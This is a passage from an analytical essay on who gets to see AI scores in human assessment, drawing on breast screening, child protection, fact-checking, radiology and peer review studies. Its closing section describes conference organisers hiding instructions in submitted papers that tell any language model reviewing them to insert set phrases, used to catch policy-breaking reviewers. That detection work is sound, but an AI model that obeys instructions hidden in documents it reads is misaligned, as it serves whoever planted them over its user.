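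The GRE's arrangement fails if the rater and the program make the same mistakes. If both overrate long, fluent essays with weak arguments, their scores agree and nobody checks the essay again. Showing the rater the program's score would make this more common. The 2022 REF proposal included an option to replace a second or third reviewer with AI. This was less strict than the GRE's arrangement because the remaining assessors would have known the AI score and could have overruled it.

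Breast screening already has a procedure suited to limiting who sees the score. In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flags something suspicious, a consensus meeting of two radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, list replacing one of the two readers with AI as one option. The remaining radiologist then reads without the AI's help, unlike radiologists who used the second-reader software of the 1990s. A flag from either the radiologist or the AI sends the case to the meeting.

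The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023, tested this arrangement on about 55,000 women. One radiologist and an AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. An AI can therefore serve as the second reader without the first reader seeing its output.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which both readers and everyone at the consensus meeting saw the AI's output. Three radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. After the consensus meetings, they had detected 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. False recalls fell much more, from 124 to 53.

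The study's figures also show that the entire net loss of 23 cancers occurred while individual radiologists were reading. Without AI, at least one reader flagged 318 cancers, and the consensus meetings dismissed 11 of them. With AI, the readers flagged 295, and the meetings again dismissed 11. If the AI had been a separate reader, its failure to flag a cancer could not have stopped a radiologist from flagging it, although the meeting might still have dismissed the case. This arrangement would also have left more false alarms for the meeting to resolve.

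The experiment is only a rough guide to ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer and reducing false recalls would matter much more. The meetings were also between two of the same three radiologists, so they were not an independent check.

### The person who settles disputes

An AI score hidden from the first assessors still influences the results if someone else uses it to choose between their marks. Suppose two assessors mark 1,000 papers independently and disagree on 300. Only the panel chair sees the AI scores, and the chair sides with whichever assessor's mark is closer to the AI's. The AI scores then decide all 300 disputes, though they have no effect on the other 700 papers. If the AI undervalues some kind of research, its scores will push the chair towards the lower mark in every dispute over that research.

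The disputed papers are probably the hardest to judge, like the cases left until last in the REF proposal, but the chair can weigh the AI score against two human opinions. AAAI's senior members were in a similar position, except that they had an AI review instead of a score.

An AI that also raises disputes can influence the result twice. In screening, its flag can send a mammogram to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists may see the same mark on the image. They could defer to it, or dismiss it because no human reader had noticed anything. Second readers in the breast screening study described earlier dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. If the radiologists at the meeting did not know whether a person or a machine had raised the flag, they would have to judge the image itself.

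The chair could also use a judgement-first workflow for the 300 disputed papers, which would show how often the AI changed the outcome.

No one needs to see the score if it is used only in a calculation. The organisation could take the middle value of the two human marks and the AI score. If the assessors give 60 and 75 and the AI gives 68, the result is 68. If the AI gives 90 instead, the result is 75. The result always falls within the range of the two human marks, so the AI has no effect when the assessors agree. However, its errors still directly affect papers on which the assessors disagree, and an organisation that has promised to leave every decision to people could not use this method.

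### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The child protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does the reverse of AAAI, showing its AI score to the people who make the first decision and hiding it from those who handle the case afterward. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool uses county records to predict the risk that a court will remove a child from the home within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20. Staff still use the tool, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

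In Allegheny County, only the call screener and the screening supervisor, who decide whether to open an investigation, can see the score (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019). Neither the courts nor the investigator who visits the family sees the score. The stated reason was to avoid biasing investigators, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017).

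The restriction also follows ethical advice from Dare and Gambrill (2017), who reviewed the tool for the county. Their *Ethical Analysis* recommended giving scores only to people who had suitable training and needed them to protect children. Dare and Gambrill worried that a high score would stigmatise families and that staff would look for evidence to confirm it. The county accepted the recommendation in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017). By 2019 it was considering whether to change the policy, but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) still describe the same restriction in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They add that investigators work in regional offices and so have little contact with the screeners.

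Even screeners do not always see a number. If a case involves a child aged 16 or under and the score is above 17, they see only a "High Risk Protocol" notice. The agency then investigates unless a supervisor approves closing the case, which happens often. Under the first version of the tool, which ran until November 2018, the agency investigated 61% of cases in the top category and 31% of those with low scores. An investigator can therefore infer little about a family's score from receiving the case.

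Hiding the score from investigators also made the tool easier to evaluate. After the tool was introduced, a larger share of children were both screened in and later judged to need further help. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) treats this as a real change in which families the agency investigated, because the people making the later decisions had not seen the score. If they had, they might have opened more cases just because the scores were high.

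The tool predicts removals from the home, so if investigators and judges saw a high score and became more willing to remove a child, the score would help cause the removal it predicted. The tool would then look accurate to the county, which might train the next version on the results.

The score can still affect these later stages by changing which families reach them. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports involving Black and White children before and after the tool's introduction. The gap in investigation rates narrowed by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and the comparison assumes that the gaps would have followed similar trends without it. The published data support that assumption for the years before 2016.

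The restriction may have failed at least once. In a continuing lawsuit, a family's lawyers allege that a caseworker told the parents that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk, according to NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals. If this is true, the caseworker may have learned the score from a colleague or merely guessed it, and either could have biased the decision.

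### Letting assessors choose whether to use the score

An organisation might make use of the AI score optional instead of deciding who needs it. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. Each manager could use or ignore an algorithm's rating of the employee's customer relationships. About 60% used the rating when it was high, but only about 42% used it when it was low.

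Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee. Their reluctance did not seem to come from a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

Selective use can turn an algorithm with no overall bias into a source of bias. Suppose 100 employees all deserve 3 out of 5, and the algorithm wrongly gives half of them a 4 and the other half a 2. If managers use the algorithm's ratings at the rates found in the experiment and otherwise give the correct 3, they will overrate 30 employees and underrate 21, and the average will rise to 3.09. The organisation may also trust these ratings more because an algorithm contributed to them.

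Managers were more willing to use a low rating when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, which raised use of the low rating to 63%. Letting them adjust the final rating did not have this effect. The researchers think changing the weights helped managers understand how the algorithm worked. But higher use does not show that the ratings became fairer, since a manager who can change the weights may keep changing them until the algorithm gives the rating she wants.

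Research assessors rarely have to face the people they mark, so they have less reason to avoid low scores. They may still favour a particular method or dislike a rival school of thought, and when an optional AI score agrees with that bias, they can cite it as a respectable reason for their mark.

Making assessors choose before they see the score would prevent this kind of selection, but they could still choose which papers to ask about. They would probably ask most often when they were unsure or short of time, which is when people seem most easily influenced. The organisation would then have a mixture of independent and AI-influenced marks, and could tell them apart only if the software recorded every request.

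## What is lost when a good prediction is withheld

Access rules limit how much an AI score can influence an assessor. But if the AI is accurate enough, assessors already give its scores too little weight, and a rule that reduces its influence makes their judgements worse. The case against access limits therefore starts with how much weight a prediction deserves.

### The best weight for an AI score

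Take the earlier example of an assessor whose marks are typically 10 points from the right one and an AI that is typically 5 points out, with unrelated errors. If neither is too high or too low on average, a final mark that gives the AI score a weight of w has an average squared error of:

(1 − w)² × σh² + w² × σa²

Here σh is the human's typical error and σa is the AI's. Raising w shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when these two effects balance, at (1 − w) × σh² = w × σa², which gives:

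best weight on the AI = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

If an assessor is typically 10 points out and the AI is typically 5 points out, the best weight for the AI score is 100 / 125 = 0.8, and the final mark is typically 4.5 points out. An assessor who moves only halfway to the AI score is typically 5.6 points out, which is worse than the AI alone. She improves on the AI only if she gives its score a weight above 0.6.

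People typically move 48% of the way towards advice with a good reputation. That is about right if the adviser is as accurate as they are, but too little if the adviser is twice as accurate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses the same formula for a person who weighs advice by how precise she believes it to be. On this model, an assessor can give the AI too little weight even if she judges its accuracy perfectly. If the AI's typical error is 5 points and hers is 10, but she thinks hers is also 5, she will give the AI a weight of only 0.5.

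The best weight changes if the errors are related, perhaps because the assessor and the AI both rely on a paper's citations. If their errors have correlation ρ:

best weight on the AI = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between the AI's errors and the assessor's raises the best weight on the AI's score to 0.89. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the assessor's own mark adds nothing. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following an AI that is more accurate than the assessor. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but combining their marks improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent.

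Qualities the panel values but the AI doesn't measure have the opposite effect. Suppose the panel also wants to reward work that opens up a new field, which should typically move a paper's mark by 10 points, and the AI ignores this. The AI's typical error, measured against what the panel wants, is then √(5² + 10²) = 11.2 points. If the assessor accounts for this quality and her typical error is still 10, the best weight on the AI falls to 0.44. An organisation that tested the AI only on the qualities it could easily check would still think the best weight was 0.8.

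### Fact-checkers who followed the AI too little

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied a task with verifiable answers. Online participants in the United States judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

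The researchers wanted to know which statements the AI should decide alone, which it should leave to people, and how much of its prediction those people should see. There are too many possible arrangements to test them all, so they worked out the best one in steps:

1. They adjusted the AI's probabilities to match reality, so that about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true.
2. They showed 1,501 people the exact probabilities for 30 statements each, and recorded how often people were right at each probability.
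3. They compared this with simply following the AI. Following a probability of 80% is right 80% of the time, so if people do worse than that, the AI should decide those statements alone.
4. They used the pattern of people's accuracy to decide how much to reveal about the other statements. People were right about 73% of the time when the AI's figure was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%, but only about 63% when it was near the middle. Blurring a low and a high figure into one middling message would therefore lose accuracy, so full disclosure was best.
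5. They predicted the accuracy of five arrangements and tested them on about 2,000 new people.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, but statements that are easy for the AI also seem to be slightly easier for people. All five predictions were still within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI alone.

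| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI prediction | 68.9% |
| People | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI | Nothing | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No prediction for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The exact probability | 74.9% |

When people had to decide every statement, hiding the AI's probability lowered their accuracy by about 3.5 points. The best arrangement let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and showed people its exact probability for the rest. Showing the probability for those remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit came from acting on the AI's confident predictions, which didn't require showing people any predictions. An organisation willing to let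 an AI decide some cases alone could therefore hide the AI's scores from assessors and lose almost no accuracy.

Selective automation worked because people followed the AI's confident predictions too little, and so did worse on those statements than if they had copied the AI. People were more useful when the AI was unsure. When it gave a probability of 50%, which amounts to a guess, they got 62% right.

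Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's information would have added only 0.1. Feedback on their own mistakes might help such people more than reassurance about the AI.

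Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Without AI, they spent an average of 48 seconds on a statement. Seeing the AI's probability cut the time by about seven seconds when it was above 75%, but by only one second when it was between 25% and 75%. Some of this was sensible, since the AI was usually right when it was confident, and the quality of people's own information fell only slightly. But although they checked less, they still overruled the AI too often.

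The researchers later estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, they would get an estimated 83.0% right. The best split of decisions between people and the AI would reach 86.7%. People would decide about 14% of the statements, but on most of those they would barely improve on the AI. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. If they knew how much better the newer model was, they might follow it more.

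### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

We might expect professionals to use a good prediction better than online participants do. In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

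Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to them, but did not make the assessments more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave a condition a very low probability and reduced accuracy when they were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

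The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. That alone would have reduced the benefit without causing harm, because a small move in the right direction is still an improvement. The harm came from also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance that the patient has it, then sees that the AI's estimate is 30%. If she treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. She would reach about 72% if she gave the figure full weight, and about 50% even at the low weight the radiologists used. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so she should probably have lowered hers.

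The best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For cloudy areas in the lungs, radiologists would handle 51% of cases if missing the condition was harmful enough, most of them without the AI. Showing radiologists the predictions also slowed them by about 4%.

Both experiments suggest that an access rule should depend on how confident the AI is. Its confident predictions are worth using, preferably without asking a person to confirm them, while its uncertain ones add little for fact-checkers and can mislead radiologists. The 2022 REF proposal would have done nearly the opposite by withholding AI scores until only the difficult papers were left.

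### When adding a person lowers accuracy

These results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

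The outcome depended heavily on which of them was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the analysis found both patterns using the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
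| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. This is a problem for human oversight, because people are worst at telling good AI advice from bad on the tasks where they most need advice.

The comparison with the better of the two is demanding because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. Results also varied widely between experiments, and more than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance, too few to show whether this helped.

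If the law or an organisation's own rules require a person to decide, the gain of 0.64 is the more relevant figure. It comes from comparing people with and without AI help, so hiding the AI completely would give up a gain of that kind. The shortfall of 0.54 matters if the AI could decide alone. AI has overtaken people on many more tasks since these experiments, so adding a human decision-maker probably lowers accuracy more often now.

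### Diagnosis in 2026

In medicine, the AI's advantage can now be large. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that challenge one another's conclusions before settling on a diagnosis. MAI-DxO and physicians each started with a short description of a simulated patient, then asked questions and ordered tests.

On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Generalist physicians were right 36.1% of the time with reference materials and 22% without them. On 325 emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* adds that the system's tests would have cost between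 a third and half as much as the physicians'.

Most of this advantage came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the difficult cases right by itself, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which also notes that the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases did not take part. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an OpenAI model also matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real cases from a Boston emergency department.

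With a gap this large, overruling the AI even occasionally can substantially reduce accuracy. Suppose the AI diagnoses 100 of the difficult cases and a physician replaces 20 of its answers, chosen at random, with her own. If both perform at their usual rates, the number of correct diagnoses falls from 83 to about 74. She can avoid this loss only if she is good at spotting the cases the AI got wrong.

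A judgement-first workflow could lose much more of the AI's benefit, because experts seldom revise their initial judgements. The AI would be right and the physician wrong on at least 47 of the 100 cases. If she switched to the AI's answer as rarely as the prostate radiologists did, in about a fifth of disagreements, she would correct only nine or ten of those 47. Physicians would probably switch more often for an AI this much better than they are, but Microsoft's study did not test physicians working with the system, so it doesn't show how well they would use its advice.

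### Judgements with no agreed right answer

All of these comparisons need a right answer, and even in medicine that answer can be uncertain. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases prepared for Microsoft's benchmark and corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses. In the radiology experiment, accuracy meant agreement with the average opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The fact-checking researchers examined 20 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Still, a patient either has a disease or does not, and better evidence could usually settle the question.

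For research quality, no such evidence exists. If an AI predicts panel grades with a typical error of 5 points, that error is measured against the panel's opinion, which may itself be wrong. If the panel undervalues some kind of work, an AI that undervalues it too will look more accurate. An organisation can estimate part of its assessors' error from how much they disagree. If two independent marks typically differ by 14 points, each assessor's typical error is about 10, not counting any bias the assessors share. Running the same AI repeatedly is even less informative about the AI's error, since it can make the same mistake every time.

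Hiring and sentencing decisions can be checked against outcomes, but only for some people. An employer sees how well the people it hired perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. A court can learn whether the people it released committed another crime, but not whether those it imprisoned would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Even complete records of outcomes would not be enough to determine what sentence an offender should receive, because that also depends on what the offender deserves.

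In fields where there is no right answer, the lack of one weakens the claim that assessors should give an AI score a weight of 0.8, but it also makes it hard to show that following the score makes their marks worse. Limits on access in these fields therefore need a justification other than accuracy.

One reason to withhold even a good prediction is to keep assessors' judgments independent. An assessor who gives an AI score a weight of 0.8 passes on four fifths of any bias in it. If the AI undervalues qualitative research by 10 points, a whole panel that gives its scores this weight could undervalue such research by 8, with no disagreement to reveal the mistake. Giving the AI a high weight is therefore riskiest when nobody can check its scores against a right answer.

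Legitimacy is another reason, since people may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if a qualified person has considered their case. However, a preference for human decisions doesn't by itself justify hiding the AI score. In the fact-checking experiment, when people had to decide every statement, they did better with the AI's probability than without it. To justify hiding the score, one must also argue that the person should reach her own view rather than just approve the result. Many applicants would probably agree that she should. An organisation doesn't really keep a promise of expert judgement if it wants its experts to move 80% of the way to an AI score.

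Seeing an AI score can also make it harder for assessors to account for their marks. If an applicant asks why he received a 62, an assessor who reached that mark on her own can point to weaknesses in the application. If she first thought it deserved a 70 and lowered the mark because the AI gave it a 60, she has no reasons of her own for the reduction. The AI could give reasons, but they may not be what produced its score.

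An organisation has to weigh its reasons for hiding a prediction against the accuracy it gives up. A hospital that hid a much better diagnosis from its physicians to protect their independence would expose patients to a large and measurable risk. A research funder that hides a predicted grade may also be withholding something useful, but it usually cannot show that the prediction is closer to the grade the work deserves than its assessors' marks are.

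## Testing and enforcing an access rule

In research assessment, organisations usually decide how much weight an AI score deserves by comparing it with the assessors' own marks. This comparison works only if the assessors can't see the AI scores. Otherwise, some of them copy the scores, which makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

### Inflated agreement

Suppose an AI and assessors who never see its scores would give the same grade to 70 of every 100 papers. The organisation then shows the assessors the scores. On the 30 papers where they would have disagreed, they adopt the AI's grade 40% of the time, which adds 12 papers to the 70:

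measured agreement = 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.40) = 0.82

The records now show 82% agreement, although the AI is no better than before. Nobody could recover the true figure from the 82% alone, because it could also come from an AI that agrees with independent assessors 82% of the time and that nobody copies, or from one that agrees with them 55% of the time and whose answer assessors adopt in 60% of disagreements. The trend can also mislead if assessors come to trust the AI and adopt its answer in 60% of disagreements instead of 40%. Measured agreement then rises to 88%, and the organisation may think the AI has improved.

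Some of the 12 changed grades may be real corrections, but they are no longer evidence that the AI was right, because they came from the AI.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this inflation in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and decided which of 20 labels applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

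The unaided groups chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. Groups that saw its suggestions chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 labels against each set of human labels. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

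The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to show. Groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19 excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while unaided groups found four.

The unaided labels were not necessarily right. Workers often disagreed about them, and GPT-4 agreed more closely with another model, Llama, than with the unaided workers. The two models may have interpreted the labels similarly to each other but differently from people, or the workers may have been careless and benefited from the suggestions. In either case, 0.79 does not measure how well GPT-4 reproduces people's independent judgement.

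In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts each assigned topics to the paragraphs of one interview unaided and of another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 44% without suggestions and 72% with them. One expert's agreement rose from 29% to 84%, and another's only from 60% to 62%. The interviews also differed, which may explain some of these changes.

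Inflated agreement on single cases doesn't always change the overall conclusion. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) examined TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Professional assessors graded how relevant passages were to search queries, and saw an AI's grades for some queries but not others. The researchers then ranked the competing systems twice, once by the assessors' grades and once by the AI's.

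For individual queries, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.62 when the assessors couldn't see the AI's grades and 0.72 when they could. When the researchers averaged each system's results over about 30 queries, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.87, respectively. The comparison is rough because the queries differed between the groups, but it suggests that copied grades may do little harm when an organisation only needs averages over many cases. The AI's influence on individual cases does matter for grant applicants, who each get a single result.

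### Rubber-stamped labels as training data

The damage can grow if developers use the assessors' marks to improve the AI. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), by the computer scientist Laura Dietz and colleagues, is about AI judges, language models that grade the output of other AI systems. It calls people's uncritical approval of a language model's labels the "Rubber-Stamp Effect".

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* explains how anchoring can feed errors back into an AI judge. A person corrects the judge's scores when she disagrees with them, and developers often give those corrections back to the judge as examples to follow. If the person has been anchored, she leaves some wrong scores in place, and the judge receives them as human-approved. In the earlier example, 12 of the AI's 30 disputed grades would return to it in this way. If the AI undervalued qualitative research,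 its next version would receive more examples of the same error.

Having people grade before they see the AI's scores removes the anchor, but according to the essay this is slow, and people working alone interpret a complex standard differently. They also tend to change their criteria as they see more cases. Dietz proposes instead that experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and that the AI search each answer for it. This suits answers with checkable content better than judgements of a paper's originality.

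### Designing a test

An organisation can measure both the AI and its influence if it plans the test before assessors see any scores.

| Part of the test | What it measures | Extra human work |
|---|---|---|
| Random blind sample | Agreement between the AI and independent judgement | None if people would read the cases anyway; otherwise a full reading of each |
| Random assignment to access rules | The effect of each rule on marks | Little, unless the test also needs reference marks |
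| Planted wrong scores | How far assessors follow errors | A second reading of each live case |
| Logs of reveal times and revisions | Weight of advice, and whether assessors follow the procedure | Almost none |

The organisation should choose the blind sample at random, because managers who pick the cases may favour easy ones. The people who judge it should not see AI scores for any other cases either, since they could learn to imitate the AI, as Green and Chen's workers seem to have done. If true agreement is 70%, a sample of 200 cases has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and a sample of 800 halves that. UKRI plans to compare AI assessments with past grant decisions, which provides such a sample with little extra work because people have already made the decisions.

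Blind marking also gives up any time the AI would have saved. Choi's experts worked through 225 words a minute with AI suggestions and 96 without, excluding one expert who was interrupted. But Schroeder's workers were no faster with suggestions, so blind marking may not always take longer.

To test whether a judgement-first workflow is better than a score-first one, the organisation has to assign assessors to the workflows at random, because a blind sample alone cannot show this. If assessors choose for themselves, those who trust the AI most may choose to see its score first, and the results will mix the effect of their attitudes with the effect of the rule.

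Each group needs about 195 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 82%, and about 1,250 for a rise from 70% to 75%. These figures assume independent judgements, but one assessor's marks tend to resemble each other, so a test with many cases and few assessors can still be unreliable.

Agreement also doesn't show which workflow gives better marks. To find out, the organisation needs reference marks from experts who have seen neither the AI scores nor the assessors' marks. Having three experts read each of 200 cases adds 600 readings, probably the largest cost of the test.

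Planted errors show more directly whether assessors are checking. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends randomly flipping some of the AI's labels and rewarding people who catch the errors. With marks out of 100, the organisation could instead raise a random half of the AI scores by 10 points and lower the rest by 10. If the assessors' average final marks for the two halves then differ by 6 points, 30% of the artificial 20-point gap has carried over into their marks.

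Showing assessors an altered AI score for a live application would be unfair unless someone who had not seen that score marked the application again before the decision. Using past applications avoids that problem, but assessors may take less care when their marks don't affect a decision. They should also know beforehand that some scores will be false, which will probably make them more alert than usual. A low error rate in the test is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

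Logs cost little, so they can be kept permanently. The software can record when an assessor opened the paper, what mark she entered, when the AI score appeared, and whether she changed her mark. This can show when an assessor enters a provisional mark ten seconds after opening a 30-page paper, perhaps just to reveal the AI's. The logs don't cover what she does on another screen.

### Assessors with their own chatbot

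An assessor who can't see the official score can ask a chatbot for one. Even AAAI, which withheld the AI review until reviewers had submitted their ratings, could not prevent this. Chatbot use also contaminates the blind sample. Suppose a fifth of the blind assessors in the first example consult a chatbot that gives the same grades as the official AI, and adopt its grade in 40% of the cases where they disagree with it. Blind agreement with the AI then appears to be 72.4% instead of 70%, and the measured effect of showing the official score shrinks from 12 points to 9.6.

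The best-known estimate of how often reviewers hand their work to AI comes from ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's AI-detection software classified 15,899 of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for human-written ones. Emi argues that reviewers must have let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because polishing a review would not raise its score. That is plausible, but the gap may also exist because more lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI.

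Pangram sells detection software, but other evidence suggests that the software can recognise AI text. It classified none of the ICLR 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT was released, as fully AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found 58 cases in which ICLR 2026 authors had accused a particular reviewer of using AI, and Pangram had independently flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists another study with a similar estimate of about 20% for ICLR in 2025 and a lower estimate of about 12% for the journal *Nature Communications*.

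A harder problem is telling an AI's opinion from a person's opinion that an AI has reworded. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on human reviews written before ChatGPT and on versions that language models had generated or polished. Pangram, one of the detectors, caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones. But it classified 3.1% of the polished human reviews as AI-written.

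That error rate is too small to explain the ICLR estimate. Plagiarism Today reports that there were 75,800 reviews, so even if reviewers had polished every one, Pangram would have wrongly flagged only about 2,350. But real reviewers may be less careful than the researchers. Detectors flagged polished reviews significantly more often when the model was also given the paper or wasn't told to preserve the content. Some reviewers write brief notes and have a model expand them. Saha and colleagues therefore think the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

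*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases by comparing a review's points with those in several AI reviews of the same paper. AI reviews tend to make the same points, while people raise more unusual ones. The method misclassified less than 3.5% of human reviews that a language model had only refined as fully AI-generated. That is close to Pangram's 3.1%, although the two tests used different reviews.

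Newer detectors have not solved the problem. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its detectors often labelled polished human reviews as AI-written. With a threshold strict enough to avoid this, they missed most of the AI-written reviews.

None of these tools detects anchoring. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a score and then writes her own review to fit it leaves no AI text to find, while one who reaches her own view and dictates it to a chatbot may be flagged. Researchers can survey reviewers about this directly. News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges* describes a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI tools, but only about 19% said they used them to evaluate methods, statistics or experimental design. Reviewers may under-report uses that journals forbid, so the second figure could be too low.

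### Traps and penalties

Organisers can also detect violations by hiding instructions in the papers under review. For ICML 2026, they hid text in each paper instructing any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews at 1 in 10,000.

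The trap mostly catches people who upload the paper to a model and paste its answer straight into the form. In the ICML experiment described earlier, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using a model said they had used one, so the trap probably missed many of them.

Traps can also hurt innocent people. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, used hidden instructions in 2026. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer found them in a paper and at first rejected it because he thought its authors had planted them. Auer also objects that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on.

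ICLR was more cautious with its 2026 reviews. It said it would use detectors only to decide which reviews to examine, and would rely on senior committee members to identify the bad ones from evidence such as false claims or invented references. This protects reviewers from false accusations, but a reviewer who copies a competent AI review is unlikely to be caught, and such reviews are the most likely to influence a decision.

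For 2027, ICLR has added a rule that comes closer to a judgement-first workflow. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers to disclose any use of AI tools. Reviewers who use a language model to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Authors don't see this material, but senior organisers may check it. If the original differs substantially from the final review, or if AI wrote the original, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers or restrict their future submissions.

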